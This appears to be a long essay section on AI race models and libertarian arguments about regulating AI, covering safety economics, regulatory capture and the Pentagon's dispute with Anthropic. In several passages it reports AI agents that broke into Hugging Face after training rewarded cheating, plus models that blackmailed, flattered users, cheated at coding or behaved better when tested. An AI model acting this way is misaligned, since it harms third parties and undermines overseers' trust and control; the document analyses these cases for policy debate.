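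More recently, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. The paper identifies a market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, since a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster its rivals cause. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can each improve outcomes in some circumstances. The finding that less competition can help complicates a common objection to regulation, that it protects the largest firms from competition. However, Armstrong and colleagues' model, at least, ignores what a lone winner might do with its power.

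People may not calculate as these models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, designed by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose a safe or an unsafe step in each round. An unsafe step brings 1.5 times as much progress but raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. In an experiment with a similar stylised race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices were linked to the opponent's behaviour, the player's position in the race and how the first round went. These analyses were not preregistered, so the findings need confirmation. Players also put only themselves at risk, so the experiment did not test whether they would take more chances at other people's expense.

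### When a safety rule does harm

Not all economic models support regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models firms that can follow safety procedures or ignore them. A firm that ignores them works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

In a short race, the final prize far outweighs any earnings on the way. If every firm hurries, the prize comes *s* times as fast, but each firm has a probability *p* of losing its winnings. So the firms would collectively earn more by taking care if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

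That is not enough to make firms careful. A careful firm gets half the prize against another careful firm and nothing against one that hurries. A hurrying firm gets the whole prize against a careful firm and half against another hurrying firm, three times as much in total. Care therefore spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). For firms that can work 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent.

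| Chance of a setback | What firms do | What would earn them most together | Effect of a rule requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Hurry | Hurrying | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Hurry | Taking care | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take care | Taking care | None |

In a long race, where firms depend mainly on current sales, the problem can be the reverse. Careful strategies spread, and at some fairly low levels of risk firms are so careful that they would earn more with less monitoring. A government that mistook a long race for a short one could therefore make things worse with a rule that seemed sensible.

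This supports the libertarian warning that a regulator needs information it may not have. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average earnings of the competing firms. In the basic model a setback hurts only the firm that took the risk, and in an extension it also hurts the other competitors. Counting harm to the public would lower the 33 per cent threshold, so a rule would help at lower levels of risk, while including the public's gains from getting useful AI sooner would raise the threshold. Adding competitors to a short race widens the range in which a rule helps, because a single firm that hurries can beat all the careful ones.

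### How much a common rule could achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers advancing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule limiting how much of its computing power each developer may use to make models more capable would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent. If only one developer followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall much less.

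Gan also tries to separate the effect of the contest for the prize from that of the externality. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but the contest's share depends on which force is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent.

These shares do not show that competition matters more than harm to the public, because the externality here is only the harm that one developer's speed does to the other developers. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' combined earnings, and a rule that also included everyone else's losses might be even stricter.

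In the model, the White House Accord might achieve little because it audits safety but does not limit speed, so each developer still gains as much by going faster. Even if every developer had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, five times what Gan assumes it would otherwise spend, the risk would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. But this result follows partly from an assumption that safety knowledge depends more on time than on spending, so that five times the spending makes safety research only about 62 per cent faster.

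Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers devote half their computing power to making models more capable, then works out how intense the contest must be for them to choose this. The model therefore explains an assumed race rather than predicting one. If the racing risk were below about 11.8 per cent, no level of intensity would produce the assumed race.

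For alignment, the model's most important assumption is that delay gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safer. It assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. MIRI's researchers gave up on their main programme because they saw far less progress than that. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower race would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

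### Whether rivals can restrain each other

The two developers in the invented example choose only once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which may let them avoid the worst outcome without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

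The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader sometimes waits for safety to catch up, because going faster would endanger its own future profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety advances at half the racing speed. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year, both firms would be better off slowing to the pace of safety.

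Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as a reason to expect firms to show some restraint out of self-interest. But the firms respond to the danger to their own profits, and a risk too small to slow them down could still be far too large for the public. The model also takes safety progress as given, so it cannot show whether firms would pay for alignment research.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Requiring developers to disclose what their in-house systems can do might therefore make voluntary restraint easier to maintain.

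Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model of a race between two fully hostile teams, with *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capabilities. The conclusions differ because these teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use the information to respond when a rival speeds up. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help if AI develops slowly enough for rivals to react.

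Similar reasoning may apply to governments, since no shared law binds them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that must either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The outcome depends on how much the winner gains over the loser and how much harm an uncontrolled system would do, and governments disagree about both.

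### Whether customers pay for alignment

In race models, safety usually slows a developer down. But better alignment can also help a developer win, because customers want AI that does what they tell it to. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, a reader made a related objection to Armstrong and colleagues' model, saying that teams may need to be safe in some respects for their AI to be effective at all.

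The race may also be less intense than in the models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, says that most existing models assume the winner takes all, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. A developer would then lose less by coming second, and so less by slowing down to take care. The review adds that many of the worst risks may fall first on developers and their users, which gives both a reason to want safety.

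*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally examines the argument that market incentives encourage safety. In its setup, one company supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies have a reason to pay for safety. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and receives only part of the benefit. A legal minimum raises safety, though a strict one might drive the supplier out of the market.

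Tsoy's results concern less serious errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The results support the claim that markets reward some kinds of alignment, especially where a failure harms the buyer and the buyer can tell that it happened.

The main reply is that buyers cannot see misalignment that appears only rarely or under weak supervision. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A firm that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the problem, so it will probably rate the model as highly as one without the fault. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay more for the safer one, so its developer cannot recover the cost of making it safer.

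The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack could behave far better when set up like the commercial ChatGPT, so a customer who tested it in that form might have found little wrong. Customers also could not have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy the model, because OpenAI never meant to sell it.

Han and colleagues model market discipline by assuming that nobody uses a firm's product in a round when others discover it has ignored safety. In a long race, the prospect of losing sales deters firms from ignoring safety if discovery is likely enough, but in a short race it has little effect because the final prize is worth far more than the lost sales. Customers' preferences may therefore matter least when developers believe they are close to a decisive lead.

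Some conservatives also doubt that the market will be enough. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute calls for targeted rules on transparency and accountability (*Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Transparency would address part of the problem, since buyers who knew how often each model failed could choose the safer one. But they would still have little reason to pay for preventing harm to others.

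## Libertarian objections to state control of AI

Economic models can show that developers left to themselves may take too many risks, but not that a government would choose better. Most libertarian objections concern how a government would act. They apply to some rules far more than others, so a person could accept several of them in full and still support a duty to report incidents.

### Coercing people who have harmed no one

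Rights-based libertarians hold that a company training a model on its own machines has not yet violated anybody's rights, so the state may not use force against it. If the model later injures someone, that person can sue. Licensing instead requires the developer to satisfy an official before it may use its own property.

A halt is the hardest rule to defend on these terms. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposing one in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Under their version, governments would forbid anyone to hold more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and would make AI research a crime. An international coalition would destroy rogue data centres, by air strike if necessary. Chilson calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". Much of the force would be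 used against researchers who had hurt nobody and might never have built anything dangerous.

Supporters of regulation can answer that exposing people to a grave danger may itself violate their rights. A man who stores explosives in a block of flats has wronged his neighbours before anything goes off. Suing afterwards also works only if the company can pay. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whose views are mostly libertarian, imagines a company worth $800 billion whose model helps someone do $5 trillion of damage in a cyberattack.

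Libertarians need a threshold for how much risk justifies state intervention, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk, and a state that could forbid any risk could forbid driving. A theory of rights does not specify that threshold. Two people could hold the same theory and still disagree about a training run because one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

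Disclosure and audit requirements are milder, but they still force a company to reveal information or admit inspectors when nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. A strict rights theorist would accept them only if the company agreed to them by contract, for instance as a condition of selling to the government. The same theorist would not raise this objection to making a company pay compensation for proven harm.

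### What a regulator could know

Hayek set out the knowledge problem in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), arguing that prices coordinate people's decisions in a way that a central planner cannot. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why. A planner would have to find out how much tin each manufacturer could do without.

Much of the knowledge about AI safety is scattered in the same way. The people who train a model learn which data cause trouble and which warning signs matter, and what they learn may be out of date within a year. Researchers also do not know which alignment methods will work on systems more capable than people. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn suggests in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* that there are nearly as many theories of what AI safety should look like as there are theorists.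 If a regulator picked the wrong one, it would impose its mistake on every company at once, whereas rivals of a company that picks badly are still free to try something else.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues on similar grounds that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the state should step in only when somebody makes a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm. He thinks courts, existing law and ordinary adaptation can deal with most problems as they arise. He contrasts this approach with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that an invention is safe. Requiring approval before release conflicts with his position more than almost any other rule short of a ban.

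The price mechanism Hayek described is weakest at preventing the harms that most worry supporters of regulation. Prices coordinate what people know about tin because somebody pays for tin, but nobody pays an AI developer to prevent a disaster that would harm outsiders. The developer's staff may know far more than any regulator and still have little reason to use that knowledge to protect the public.

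Thierer's approach depends on people noticing and surviving mistakes. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, since the damage was limited and OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and the company learned from this only after a break-in at another firm. Thierer also allows an exception for serious harm, so part of his dispute with supporters of regulation is about how much evidence that exception should require.

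The knowledge a regulator needs depends on the rule. Hayek's argument barely applies to incident reporting, which spreads knowledge that would otherwise stay inside one firm. An auditor needs enough expertise to tell a good safety argument from a bad one. An official who approves models needs more, because a wrong refusal can deprive the public of something useful that nobody will ever see. Officials could enforce a halt by counting chips, without understanding alignment, but they would need knowledge that researchers don't yet have to decide when to lift it.

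### Capture by the largest companies

The economist George Stigler dropped Hayek's assumption that regulators, though perhaps ignorant, mean well. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. For instance, an established firm can use a rule to keep newcomers out.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a rule that also suited the bootleggers.

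The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" account of regulation to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI endangers humanity, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would profit if regulation left them in a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source models. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted, and pointed out that America's largest banks had grown larger after the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that such rules might burden, so he also had a financial interest in the outcome.

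1a3orn describes how licensing could produce that cartel. A law requires a licence to train any model above a set size, and open-source developers cannot meet the conditions, which assume that the model stays on the developer's own servers. Customers then have to buy from the few licensed companies, whose profits double. In another story, a regulator approves large requests for computing power from leading AI companies and defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms. It rejects a small team that wants to study how neural networks work, even though the agency exists to promote that kind of research.

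AI companies' lobbying fits Stigler's account better than Andreessen's. In June 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of their planned AI law while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. These interviews record informed opinion rather than measured influence, and the companies' requests became stronger in 2026. But a regulator can serve the firms it oversees by demanding too little of them as well as by excluding their rivals. Lenient capture may be worse for alignment, because the public would take a regulator's approval as evidence of safety.

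Some supporters of regulation take the risk of regulatory capture very seriously. In an online discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had called capture the most likely outcome, and he feared a pause that would exempt the companies that most needed to stop. This made a pause for everyone more attractive to him, since lobbyists have less room to influence a simple rule.

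The instruments rank quite differently on capture than on rights. Approval is the most exposed, because an official decides each case and applicants have lawyers to press theirs. A halt with no exemptions offers a favoured company nothing, but exempting military projects or a few trusted laboratories would bring the problem back. Disclosure costs a large company little but could burden a small one, so much depends on where the law sets the threshold. If the economic models are right that fewer developers may race more safely, a captured licensing system could raise prices while lowering the risk of disaster.

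### Governments with ambitions of their own

Tabarrok, an economics writer, argues that officials gain little from reducing a risk to all humanity, because most of the people they would protect live in other countries or have not yet been born, and so cannot vote for them. He therefore expects governments to ignore such risks, as he says they have with public debt and climate change. Military power brings a government immediate advantages, so it may slow private companies while developing AI for its own weapons, police and propaganda, as governments did when they restricted civilian nuclear technology and built bombs. AI development might be slower overall, but a larger share of it would go to the most dangerous uses.

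He also warns that advocates lose control of an argument once politicians take it up. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news and country music.

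A successful campaign for regulation can also produce a law that works against its aims. Environmental campaigners of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study the effects of a project before they approve it. Tabarrok says the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, so it obstructs the shift to cleaner energy. He thinks the campaign's result is about the best that AI safety advocates can hope for.

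A reader of the essay asked why anyone would entrust humanity's survival to firms, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners look ahead because expected profits affect an asset's price today. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust his soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, whereas an official at the end of a term has nothing to sell. This explains why an owner would avoid damaging the farm, but not why he would avoid harming his neighbours, which doesn't affect the farm's price. Most of the harm that worries supporters of regulation similarly falls on others.

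Kokotajlo accepts that regulation often fails but thinks that leaving AGI unregulated would be worse. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts this reasoning because people who believe disaster is likely will gamble on drastic measures, and if they are wrong about the danger, the measures themselves may do the damage. He sees a significant chance that heavy regulation would cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse at alignment than companies. Kokotajlo compares regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it, but this comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes that unregulated AGI will probably lead to disaster.

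Tabarrok also does not distinguish between regulating AI companies and building military AI. A state can build military AI whether or not it regulates companies, so refusing to regulate them does not prevent an arms race. If companies do much of the basic research, slowing them may even slow the military projects that use it.

His objection is most serious for rules that depend on a government's continuing goodwill, such as a halt from which it could exempt itself. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal depends less on that goodwill. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals those systems are meant to have, and why anyone should believe they have them. Outsiders could then judge the evidence without relying on an agency to act on it. A government that wanted a secret project could still exempt its own laboratories, so the law would have to cover those too.

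### Vague powers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises a different fear, that a government would care a great deal about AI and would use safety rules to control it. He predicts that within 20 years AI systems will do 99 per cent of the work in armies, governments and companies, which would give whoever controls those systems power over nearly everything.

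Patel's main example is surveillance. Governments already have access to more footage and data than their staff can examine. Patel assumes 100 million cameras in the United States, one image from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units of text or image that a model processes) per image, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Using AI to watch every camera for a year would then cost about $30 billion. He also assumes that the price will keep falling tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost to about $300 million two years later.

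Patel thinks the vocabulary of AI safety would give an authoritarian leader "a fully loaded bazooka", because terms such as "catastrophic risk" can mean whatever the government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative if it criticised their tariffs, or a threat to national security if it refused to help with surveillance. They could call any model with its own sense of right and wrong an "autonomy risk" and ban it. He recalls that American intelligence agencies once collected almost every phone record in the country under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation.

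This objection concerns alignment more directly than the others. An aligned system does what somebody intends, and Patel points out that technical success could look like millions of perfectly obedient soldiers and censors. A rule requiring alignment would have to specify whose intentions count, and a government might choose its own.

Patel was writing about a dispute then under way between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It could have ended the contract, which Patel would have considered reasonable, but in March 2026 it instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that officials had previously kept for foreign adversaries. The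 designation required Pentagon contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Both laws cover sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, but their other terms differ (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

| | Law before the California court | Law before the Washington court |
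|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What else they might do | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Court set the designation aside in August | Court upheld it in September, by two judges to one |

The Washington judges held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they did not doubt the company's noble intentions but ruled that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. On that reading, an ordinary method of alignment can make a product a security risk. National Law Review adds that a software firm might qualify as a supply chain risk just because it can send updates or cut off a customer who has not paid. The dissenting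 judge warned that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

The case comes unusually close to testing Patel's claim about vague terms, because two courts applied different definitions to the same conduct and the looser definition gave the government more power. The Washington judges said they did not disagree with the California decision, which suggests that the wording accounts for much of the difference between the rulings.

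The courts' findings on the Pentagon's motive do conflict. The California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after supposedly deciding that the company might sabotage the armed forces. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026) reports that the company then asked for a rehearing. In November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive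 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Supporters of regulation can point out that neither law was an AI safety law. The absence of an AI regulator did not protect Anthropic, because the government used older statutes. A new law with narrow definitions and a right of appeal might protect companies better than current law does. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for oversight of AI, rejects Andreessen's online charge that people like him must welcome whatever control a government imposes. Wiblin replies that how a government gets involved and what it is trying to do have always mattered. He also notes that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had refused from Anthropic, which makes the alleged danger harder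 to believe.

The label also did less damage than Wiblin had feared. He thought it might destroy Anthropic, but the ban covers only work for the Defense Department, and the judges observed that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Patel had expected Anthropic to survive, and such a power can make other companies more compliant even if it doesn't ruin the one it is used against.

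Patel concedes that regulation could help companies to coordinate and that some of it is inevitable, but says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that no government would abuse. His argument is strongest against approval requirements, which would give officials a veto and terms they could use to justify it. A duty to publish safety reports would give officials much less to threaten companies with. Patel would accept bans on specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws to stop the government from building an AI surveillance state. The ban on cyberattacks would do little about misalignment. Nobody ordered the agents to break into Hugging Face, so a rule about how people use AI would have to specify who is responsible for an attack that no person chose.

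Fear of tyranny can also be a reason to support a pause. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Wei Dai, who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, supports one partly because he expects AGI to make totalitarianism more likely and wants time to prevent that.

### Rules that make AI more dangerous

1a3orn uses four short stories to make the most specific case that regulation could increase the risk of extinction. The stories are illustrations rather than forecasts, and some deliberately contradict one another, but 1a3orn expects more than one of the patterns to appear if governments regulate AI heavily.

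One story concerns what safety staff do with their time. It runs as follows:

- Congress sets up an agency to approve models before release, with standards based on the problems of the day.
- A later invention in AI leaves the standards behind. Everyone knows that the rules are out of date, but nobody has begun to change them.
- A company's new model turns out to be slightly worse than the last at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. The agency will not approve it until the company fixes this.
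- An employee on the alignment team thinks that the fault hardly matters and that the model may have dangerous abilities nobody has explored. She has looked for two months without finding any.
- Her manager tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job, because the law requires the approval and does not require her research.

The law has taken a safety researcher off safety work. This happens only if the team's size is fixed and the rule lists particular faults. If developers instead had to make their own case that a model was safe, exploring its abilities would be part of getting approval, and a company might hire more people to do it. 1a3orn anticipates such fixes and asks readers to check whether they would fail in a similar way. This one might, if officials came to expect a standard document and companies learned to produce it.

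It is also unclear what the employee would have been doing without the law, and a rule can only divert effort that a company would otherwise have made. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, had no regulator to satisfy and still could not get the computing power it asked for.

The other story to follow closely begins with a film that frightens the public:

- Congress responds with a sweeping ban. It closes the leading AI companies and forbids anyone to link more than a handful of advanced chips.
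- China, India and other countries carry on, and some American researchers move abroad. The United States cannot press every host country to stop, because it needs some of them as allies against China.
- The United States loses influence as other countries gain from the technology it has given up.
- Within one to four years, AI is as capable as it would have been, but more countries are developing it and they care less about safety.
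- American researchers have spent the interval studying weak systems, and little of what they learned applies to the strong ones.

In this story, the government harms its own cause by giving up its influence over the technology. That is a serious objection to a halt in one country, but a much weaker one to an agreement that included China and the other leading states, though the same thing might happen if such an agreement broke down. The story's last step is also open to doubt, because whether research on weaker systems carries over to stronger ones is one of the main disagreements among alignment researchers. Amodei tries to avoid this problem by proposing to slow down late, when models are more informative.

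The two stories are arguments against different policies. Detailed approval rules encourage developers to divert effort, while a sudden national halt encourages them to move abroad. Disclosure rules could divert a little effort, since somebody has to write the reports, but would probably drive almost no developers abroad.

### Doubt about the danger

Someone who thinks the danger is small can oppose regulation without these arguments, because even a well-run regulator would then do more harm than good. Chilson thinks Yudkowsky and Soares get their conclusion from their definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Under that definition, every highly intelligent system is an agent that reshapes its surroundings. But people can predict things they do not control. Chilson says language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans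 rely on traditional software that engineers can understand.

Later events have weakened that account of agents, which he published in January 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a plan that nobody had programmed, and training had rewarded similar cheating.

Chilson has a better argument, which applies Hayek's point about planners to AI. Markets and societies are too complicated for any planner to predict, and a superintelligent planner would face the same limits. People and institutions would also react to whatever it did. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that an AI could manage the world, but an AI could do great harm without that ability, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need it.

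Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, attack the same book's evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of data, and that the book's theory makes no predictions about present systems that could prove it wrong. The book's supporting material lists models that blackmailed people, cheated at coding or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are recognisably human, whereas the theory predicts alien ones.

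Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that training produces unpredictable desires. Evolution can act on a brain only through genes, which carry none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training resembles raising a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably come to condemn it too.

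Barnett and colleagues' main claim is that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares say this must fail when a system first becomes able to defeat humanity, because nobody would survive to fix that fault. Barnett and colleagues expect no such moment, because they see a long range of systems between powerless and all-powerful that can resist control in some situations but not in others. These systems would reveal problems in time to fix them. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world.

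Both sides can find support in the incidents of 2026. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system earns its score by cheating, among the most plausible future risks, and the Hugging Face attack was largely a case of it. People noticed the attack, stopped it and changed their methods, much as one would expect from the essay. But the agents were already breaking into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Correcting faults in successive versions depends on how well people look for them.

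One reader of the essay objected that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who train a system, may not appear until a system is capable enough to do it well, so its absence today proves little. Another thought it did not matter whether an AI's motives were alien, since a human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous too. The writers also have a commercial interest, because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work with AI. *You Better Mechanize* notes that the company's founders came from Epoch AI, which the post describes as an AI safety organisation. The commercial interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

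How large the danger must be to justify a delay can be partly calculated. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Barnett put the chance of catastrophe at not much more than 10 per cent and estimated the harm a one-year pause might do to people now alive. About 0.7 per cent of the population dies each year. If AI would have saved all of them, a one-year pause is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Barnett thought a pause could plausibly do this but doubted the explanations he had heard of how. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett's test makes a pause harder to justify by assuming that AI would abolish death as soon as it arrives, which is unlikely, and by leaving out future generations.

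Doubt of this kind is a strong reason to oppose a halt and a fair reason to oppose costly approvals, but a poor reason to oppose disclosure. Barnett and colleagues complain that evidence of danger is missing, and companies hold much of the evidence that might show whether the danger is real. Chilson himself favours governing risks such as cyberattacks and misuse.

### The rules a classical liberal would accept

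Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. He prefers the term "classical liberal", which to him implies that the state has proper tasks, such as national defence. He opposes almost every proposed AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and the replacement of workers. He doubts that AI threatens human existence, and he opposes pauses and bans.

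Ball's one exception is catastrophic risk, which he wants the state to help manage. By this he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power stations. He argues that protecting the country is one of the reasons for having a state, and that companies have too little incentive to prevent losses many times larger than their own value.

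He thinks his tactical reason may matter most. Security agencies will not ignore software that can be used as a weapon, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic convinced him that they may try to seize control of it once they understand it. He considers a state monopoly on advanced AI the worst outcome. Libertarians who deny the risks will have no say in how far the state may go, so he would rather they help define a narrow role for it now. Patel draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

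Ball proposes private institutions between the government and developers that would do useful safety work and give officials some control, but not too much. He describes this with a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". In an interview with Wiblin, he warned that early rules are hard to undo and can cause the outcome they were meant to avoid. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but supports its successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. He would also rather regulate companies than set thresholds for training computation, which he expects to become outdated.

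Ball, a committed opponent of regulation, thus accepts disclosure and some outside checking but rejects a halt. His exception covers only misuse by people. The Hugging Face attack fits neither the risk he would regulate, because nobody intended it, nor the risk he doubts, because it came nowhere near threatening human existence. His private institutions could also examine misalignment if their remit allowed it. But if developers choose and pay them, Stigler's argument about capture applies to them as it does to a public agency.

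## Libertarian arguments for regulating AI

Ball would let the state act against misuse but not halt AI development. Some other libertarians would halt or greatly slow it because they expect misaligned AI to kill everyone. They trust governments no more than Ball does and accept most of the objections to state control, but they argue that these objections matter less when the alternative is extinction.

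### Slowness as a benefit

Consequence-based libertarians often oppose regulation because it raises the cost of doing business and research, which slows technological progress and economic growth. But someone who expects a particular technology to kill everybody within a decade or so would see slowing it as the main benefit of regulation. By 2023, several libertarians were calling for rules on AI on these grounds.

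Libertarians who favor regulating AI want to give researchers time to solve the technical problem of alignment. They do not expect government tests to catch a misaligned superintelligence, or officials to work out what an AI system ought to value. Governments tend to cause delay, which is what these libertarians want, so the objection that governments spoil whatever they touch misses the point. A better objection would be that a given rule might speed AI up, as Landau-Taylor expects if the military takes an interest, or that the danger is small enough for a bad rule to make it much worse.

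Pessimists can even support a rule that will probably do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of survival, and that a rule has a 90 per cent chance of reducing it to zero and a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 20 per cent. On average the rule doubles the chance of survival, to 2 per cent. If the starting chance were 50 per cent, the same rule would be a disaster. Gambles like this make Ngo distrust people who think doom is likely, and the calculation doesn't resolve his concern because it is only as reliable as the starting estimate.

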